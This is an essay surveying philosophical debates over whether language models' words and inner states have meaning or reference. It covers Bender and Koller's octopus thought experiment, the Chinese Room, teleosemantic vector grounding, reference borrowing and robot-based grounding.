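The linguists Bender and Koller use *form* for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define *meaning* as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey. These intents concern something outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a system cannot learn the relation from text.

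### An octopus on the cable

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually predicts B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

The octopus handles small talk well. One day A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here.

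When Bender and Koller described the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice, partly because they have had more to learn from than the octopus, which may never have seen a message about bears. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings and often on pictures, and Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from data that go beyond form.

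But they also said that more text would not help, because people keep finding new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This overlooks a network's ability to generalise by applying a pattern to words it has never seen in that pattern, as Llama did with "cat map cat". Their forecast about behaviour was too pessimistic, but their claim about meaning still has to be assessed.

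*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects that this claim follows from how Bender and Koller define meaning. Their definition puts intents outside the text, but that alone doesn't show that nobody could infer them from the text. Physicists, for example, infer particles from photographs that show only the tracks the particles leave.

### How the octopus differs from the man in the room

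*Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023) calls the octopus thought experiment a variant of the Chinese Room, but the two are used to argue for different claims.

| | Chinese Room | Octopus |
|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | a man who understands English and knows what hamburgers are | an intelligent animal that knows no language and has never been on land |
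| What it learns | nothing, since other people wrote the rules | statistical patterns, which it finds for itself |
| How well it converses | perfectly, by assumption | well, until a reply requires knowledge of the world |
| What the story denies | that running a program is enough for understanding | that text is enough for learning meaning |

Fluent conversation is therefore no evidence against Searle's argument, but it is evidence against Bender and Koller's prediction that a system without meaning would eventually be detected.

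The octopus also has a mind, so its difficulty cannot come from being only a program. If someone lowered a coconut into the water and typed the word, the octopus might begin to learn what it meant. Searle would say that this could not teach a computer the meaning as long as the computer was only running a program.

Some of the octopus's failure has little to do with meaning. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) points out that "understanding" can mean knowledge of structure, which text can supply, or the ability to act in the world, which also takes motor skills. Someone who has only read about violins cannot play one, but can still know what the word "violin" means.

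### What a learner can recover from true statements

Bender and Koller also imagine training a model on Java programs and then asking it to run one. They concede that such code often includes tests, which state what the code should produce. In Python, for example, `x = 3; assert x == 3` gives a hint about what `=` does. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a model could learn from unlimited hints of this kind.

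Their learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always receives the correct answer. It *emulates* the language if it can turn every expression into a representation that shows which expressions have the same value in any given context.

Their first theorem is that this is possible when every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. The learner goes through possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one with the same value as the expression, and uses that string's place in the order as the representation. In a language of sums, the searches for `2+6` and `5+3` both stop at `8`, so both expressions get the same representation.

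The second theorem is that emulation can be impossible when values depend on context. In the example, each program contains a number n and prints whether n is less than M. The learner can see n but not M, which may be infinite, and has to represent whether "n is less than M" always has the same value as "True". Suppose it asks about every n up to 1,000 and the answer is always yes. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. The learner has the same evidence in both cases and so forms the same representation, but the right answers differ from n = 1,001 onwards. Asking more questions would only raise the number at which they start to differ.

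Merrill and colleagues require the learner to be right in every context, and they assume that an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text. They expect a similar limit to apply to English, but their proofs do not cover it.

The second theorem is less of a problem for text in particular than it first appears. It reflects a limit on what anyone can learn from finitely many observations, even someone who can see and act in the world. A person who could run these programs for any chosen n, but could not look up M, would face the same limit.

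The first theorem is also limited, because the learner's number for `2+6` records which other expressions are equal to it but does not connect it with eight of anything. As with Hofstadter's hyphens, expressions about another subject would get the same numbers if they had the same pattern of equalities. The learner recovers a structure, but Bender and Koller could still ask what links it to the world.

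### Meaning as a place among other words

In 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied to Bender and Koller that conceptual role accounts for much of meaning, and that a model can learn such roles from text. The easiest case is again "and", since a model can learn its pattern of inferences this way.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye disagree in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). An electronic gate can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages without meaning "and". They hold that the pattern amounts to the concept of "and" only if A and B already stand for something that can be true or false.

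This objection is fair when the word "and" is taken on its own. It is weaker against a whole vocabulary, because a reading has to fit tens of thousands of connected words at once, and most readings would fail. Still, as the case of Oscar and his counterpart suggests, conceptual role may explain much of what a model's words mean without explaining what they refer to.

### Borrowing a name

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen gave a different reply in 2024, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe in detail. In one example, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she tells her teacher. Her statement is false, because Gödel gave that proof, but it is still about Peano. She refers to him because she got the name from people who use it for him.

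The philosopher Saul Kripke had used similar cases in the 1970s. In an example from *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a person can refer to Einstein even if his only belief about Einstein is the false one that Einstein invented the atomic bomb. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models get their words in the same way, since their training data are "forms with particular histories of meaningful use".

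On this view, the octopus refers to coconuts when it sends the word "coconut", even though it could not pick one out. Similarly, Putnam could not tell elms from beeches, but his word "elm" still referred to elms. The octopus still could not build a catapult, so a word can refer even when its user knows little about the thing it refers to and can do little with it.

Kripke added, however, that to borrow a name, one must intend to use it as other people do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention must be very slight, roughly an intention to belong to a language community. They see no clear argument either that models have this intention or that they lack it.

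### Which bat?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think speakers need more specific intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would say that what she said is false. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat she is talking about, even when her listeners would naturally take her to mean the other. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words because any set of sounds could belong to many possible languages, and they argue that a speaker has to single one out.

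Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue that language models have no such intentions. Training teaches a model to predict tokens, and the model turns "bat" into the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket. They conclude that its output is meaningless, like a sentence an ant happens to trace in the sand. People give the output an *ersatz* meaning by treating it as though a competent speaker had produced it, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that this is often a good way to learn things.

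The claim about vectors is true only of the vector the model first looks up for "bat". Attention heads then add information from the earlier words, so the later vectors for "bat" can differ between the two texts. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, Sita intends to talk about the mammal if an inner representation of that kind of bat leads her to say the word. A model might meet this modest standard if it had inner states that represented bats. The argument about a model's words therefore depends partly on what its states represent.

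A separate argument, which does not rely on details of how models work, starts from a hypothetical community whose language has the same sentences as English, with the same frequencies, but entirely different meanings. A model trained on its texts would presumably end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so nothing inside the model would reflect what the words mean.

This is a serious problem for a theory that treats content as narrow. A supporter of wide content can treat the two models like Oscar and his counterpart, and say that their contents could differ because different things caused the texts they learned from.

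### Two conditions for an inner state

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) makes the most developed case that language models' inner states refer. Harnad had asked how a program's symbols could have meaning of their own, and Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same about a language model's vectors. They distinguish five things that people call "grounding". Sensorimotor grounding links a representation to perception and movement, relational grounding links it to other words, and epistemic grounding links it to a store of knowledge. Communicative grounding comes from speakers' efforts to agree on what they are talking about. Only referential grounding links a representation to the thing it is about, and they hold that this is the kind Harnad's problem requires.

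The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions, which come from teleosemantics:

- **Information.** The state stands in a suitable causal relation to something in the world and carries information about it.
- **Selection.** The state has the function of carrying this information because of a history of selection, such as evolution or training.

In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how a model trained only on text could meet the first condition. People write about the things they see, do and hear about, so facts about those things affect what they write. The model is linked to those things through other people, as most people are to quarks and ancient cities.

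For the second condition, they rely mainly on *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Developers use it to make answers more helpful, less harmful and more accurate, often by having people rate them. Applied to capital cities, the argument is as follows:

1. Whether "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is accurate depends on Australia.
2. Fine-tuning favours inner states that lead to accurate answers.
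3. A state that carries information about which cities are capitals leads to accurate answers, so fine-tuning preserves it for that reason.
4. The state therefore has the function of carrying this information, and it misrepresents the world if it leads the model to answer "Sydney".

They suggest more tentatively that predicting text may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the board is the way to predict the next move.

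The second step is the weakest. Raters reward answers they believe are accurate, so if most of them thought that Sydney was the capital, fine-tuning would favour "Sydney". One could therefore say that training selects for agreement with raters, which usually coincides with accuracy. The frog example raises the same difficulty, because food and small, dark, moving things usually coincided too. Fine-tuning against reliable records would weaken the objection, because raters' opinions would matter less.

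### Whose contact with the world?

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, develops this objection. A frog that snaps at nothing goes hungry, so its own interactions with flies determine which of its states survive. A language model's states survive if they help to produce text that human raters approve of. The raters, unlike the model, interact with the world, so Cojocariu concludes that the model only borrows its connection to the world.

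He imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Their use of words soon changes, and "outside" comes to mean a place where they cannot breathe. The model keeps generating suggestions to step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written.

The story shows that the model has no live contact with its surroundings, but not that its states are about nothing. A settler who slept through the voyage and thought he was still on Earth might give the same advice, and that advice would be dangerous because of what it meant.

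The comparison with the frog also proves too much if it implies that what people learn through others' approval is not about the world. A child who learns the capitals from a teacher's corrections gives the answers the teacher accepts, and her thoughts are still about cities. Cojocariu can answer that the child had experience of places and things before she learned any geography.

Harnad makes a similar point in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a response to the first version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument. He agrees that most words can get their meaning from other words. Work on dictionaries had shown that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the rest. But people have to learn those 1,000 words directly, by recognising and handling the things they name, or the definitions would be circular. Blind people can learn a great deal about colours from sighted people because they understand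 the words through their other experiences, whereas a language model has no experiences to start from.

Harnad's circle of definitions is a problem for anyone who relies on relations among words. It is less of a problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière, who link a model's internal state to a city by a causal chain through writers rather than by a definition. But every human who learns from testimony has also seen and touched things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model differs substantially from the biological case because it depends completely on other people. Examples such as quarks therefore show only that indirect links can support reference for someone who also has direct links to other things.

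Harnad asks what would make words mean something *to* a language model, and says that its words now mean something only to its users. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask only what the model's states are about, and say that a state can have content in a system that has no mind and understands nothing.

### Solved or sidestepped

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, say that models avoid the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two ways a person can get from a question to a set of claims about the world, by interpreting reliable texts or by interpreting a model's output. The model's answer is sound if the texts would also lead the person to every claim in it. If someone asks what photosynthesis needs, "light and carbon dioxide" is sound even though it leaves out water, whereas "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is unsound because photosynthesis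 doesn't need soil.

A model can do well by this standard because people who know about the world wrote its training text. Floridi and colleagues say the model learns that people *say* "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris *is* the capital. They grant that some of its states may track features of the world, but regard this tracking as parasitic on human knowledge.

Most people, like language models, learned about Paris from what others said. Floridi and colleagues reply that people can give reasons for their claims, take responsibility for them and connect them with experience. These differences are good reasons to deny that a model *asserts* anything or knows what it is talking about, but it is less clear that they prevent one of its states from being about Paris.

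A state's meaning can also depend on people in two ways. The meaning of the word "eggs" on a shopping list depends on shoppers interpreting it. A child's idea of Paris depends on the teachers and authors who caused it, but not on their interpreting it afterwards. Floridi and colleagues show that a model's states depend on people as causes. To show that the states have only derived meaning, they would need to show that the states also depend on people as interpreters.

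*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, *ESPP 2026 Book of Abstracts*) argues that current use matters more than training history. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only taught it to predict text. A state inside it has the function of doing whatever contributes to this, even if nobody knows the state exists. Ancient Roman concrete survives seawater because minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, so on this account the minerals had the function of forming the plates.

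The proposal fits the practice of researchers who look inside a model to find out why it fails at its present job. It also allows for mistakes, since a state can fail to do what the job requires. But it makes a state's content depend on people's purposes. If one person uses a model to answer geography questions and another uses an exact copy to write stories about an imaginary Australia, the same state could represent a fact in one copy and not in the other. This may be acceptable for explaining how a tool works, but it will not satisfy anyone who wants to know whether the model's states have meaning independently of its users.

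### One state and several theories

Suppose researchers find a state, K, in a language model. It is active for Canberra, Paris and Tokyo and inactive for Sydney. Activating K for Sydney makes the model call Sydney a capital and say that embassies are located there. K is also active for Lagos, which was Nigeria's capital until 1991.

| Theory | What K is about | Is K wrong about Lagos? |
|---|---|---|
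| Informational, simplest form | whatever K reliably indicates, perhaps that many texts call the city a capital | no, if many texts do |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | capitals, if K's links with other cities depend on its link with capitals | yes |
| Teleosemantic | capitals, if training preserved K for making answers accurate | yes |
| Teleosemantic, as Cojocariu applies it to models | at most, which answers people approve of | only if people would reject the answer |
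| Conceptual role | something with the role of a capital, if K leads to "embassy", "government" and so on | the role alone may not settle it |
| Interpretive | capitals, if crediting the model with beliefs about them predicts its answers best | yes |
| State-space | capitals, if K's position matches that of *capital* in other systems and K has suitable causal links | yes |
| Shea's combination | capitals, if K's correlation with them explains success at a task that training stabilised | yes |
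| Function in use | capitals, while people use the model to answer questions about geography | yes |

On several of the theories, K could therefore be about capitals, but only if it meets a further condition that a probe and an intervention do not test. On Shea's theory, for example, it matters which task training has stabilised. K's correlation with what people write explains success at predicting text more directly than its correlation with capitals does, but the correlation with capitals better explains success at giving accurate answers. K might therefore come to be about capitals during fine-tuning even if its activity hardly changed.

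Searle would reject all these answers unless the model was at least potentially conscious. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the word "capital" in the model's output has no meaning without the right intentions behind it.

None of the theories in the table implies that the model *understands* what a capital is. A network that only sorted city names could contain a state like K. Something that understood capitals could presumably do more, such as explain why a government might move to a new one. A chatbot can produce such an explanation, which is evidence of a richer conceptual role. Critics who think that understanding requires consciousness or experience will not consider this evidence enough.

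### From cameras to robots

Searle's critics wanted to put the computer in a robot. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They are unnecessary if text and fine-tuning can satisfy the two conditions, and insufficient because a model that receives pictures may learn only patterns of pixels. Connecting a language model to a robot so that it can turn requests into commands also doesn't give its states anything new to refer to if a separate system does the seeing and moving. The man in the robot's head was in much the same position, since he dealt only with symbols that other parts had prepared.

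Newer systems are a better test of the robot reply. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, which learn from pictures, language, the robot's joint positions and records of movements. Training preserves at least some of their inner states because those states help the robot choose actions that have the right effect. If a robot reaches for a cup and misses because one of these states indicated the wrong location for the cup, the state has failed to do what training preserved it for, and no one has to interpret a sentence to see the mistake.

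The strength of this case depends on how the system is trained. If it only learns to copy recorded movements, it succeeds by matching the person who made them, and Cojocariu's complaint that it borrows its connection with the world applies again. The case is stronger if the system learns from whether the cup ends up on the shelf, because success then depends on what happens to the cup.

Floridi and colleagues also describe evidence that models can use a picture to predict a word. In a 2025 study by Wu and others, a matching scene made a word easier to predict than could be explained by the words that usually appear near it in text. Some attention heads carried information from the scene to the place where the model predicted the word, and disabling them made the prediction worse. Floridi and colleagues reply that a picture file is itself a representation that people made. They make a similar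 argument about robots, which they say process digital sensor data and do not experience the world as people do.

That objection has some force for photographs that people have chosen and captioned. It is weaker for a robot's own camera, whose signals change when the cup moves, much as signals from a retina do. The robot may lack experience, but Floridi and colleagues need a premise like Searle's, that nothing without experience can have states about things, to conclude that the robot's states are not about the cup.

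Harnad would be ready to believe that an independent robot understood its words if it could keep passing his Total Turing Test for a lifetime. A robot that could only handle cups would not satisfy him. Robot-control models therefore support the robot reply's claim about reference, at least for the few things they handle, but they do much less to show that a robot understands.

### Contents without human names

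Even if a model's states are about the world, they may not divide it up as people do. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that models have "alien" training histories and standards of success, and suggest that what the models' states represent may be partly or wholly alien too.

K might be an example. Newspapers often use a city's name to mean a government, as in "Paris has rejected the proposal". A state that tracked which cities journalists use this way would help a model predict the text of news articles, and it would be active for most capitals in the news. Researchers who trained a probe on a list of well-known capitals might label the state "capital". The Netherlands would test that label, because its capital is Amsterdam but its government sits in The Hague. If the state were active for The Hague and inactive for Amsterdam, the label would be wrong.

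Such a state could still be about something real, namely a group of cities for which English has no single word. The model's *word* "capital" might refer to capitals, because the people it learned from use it that way. We therefore can't reliably infer what a model's inner states are about from what its words refer to.
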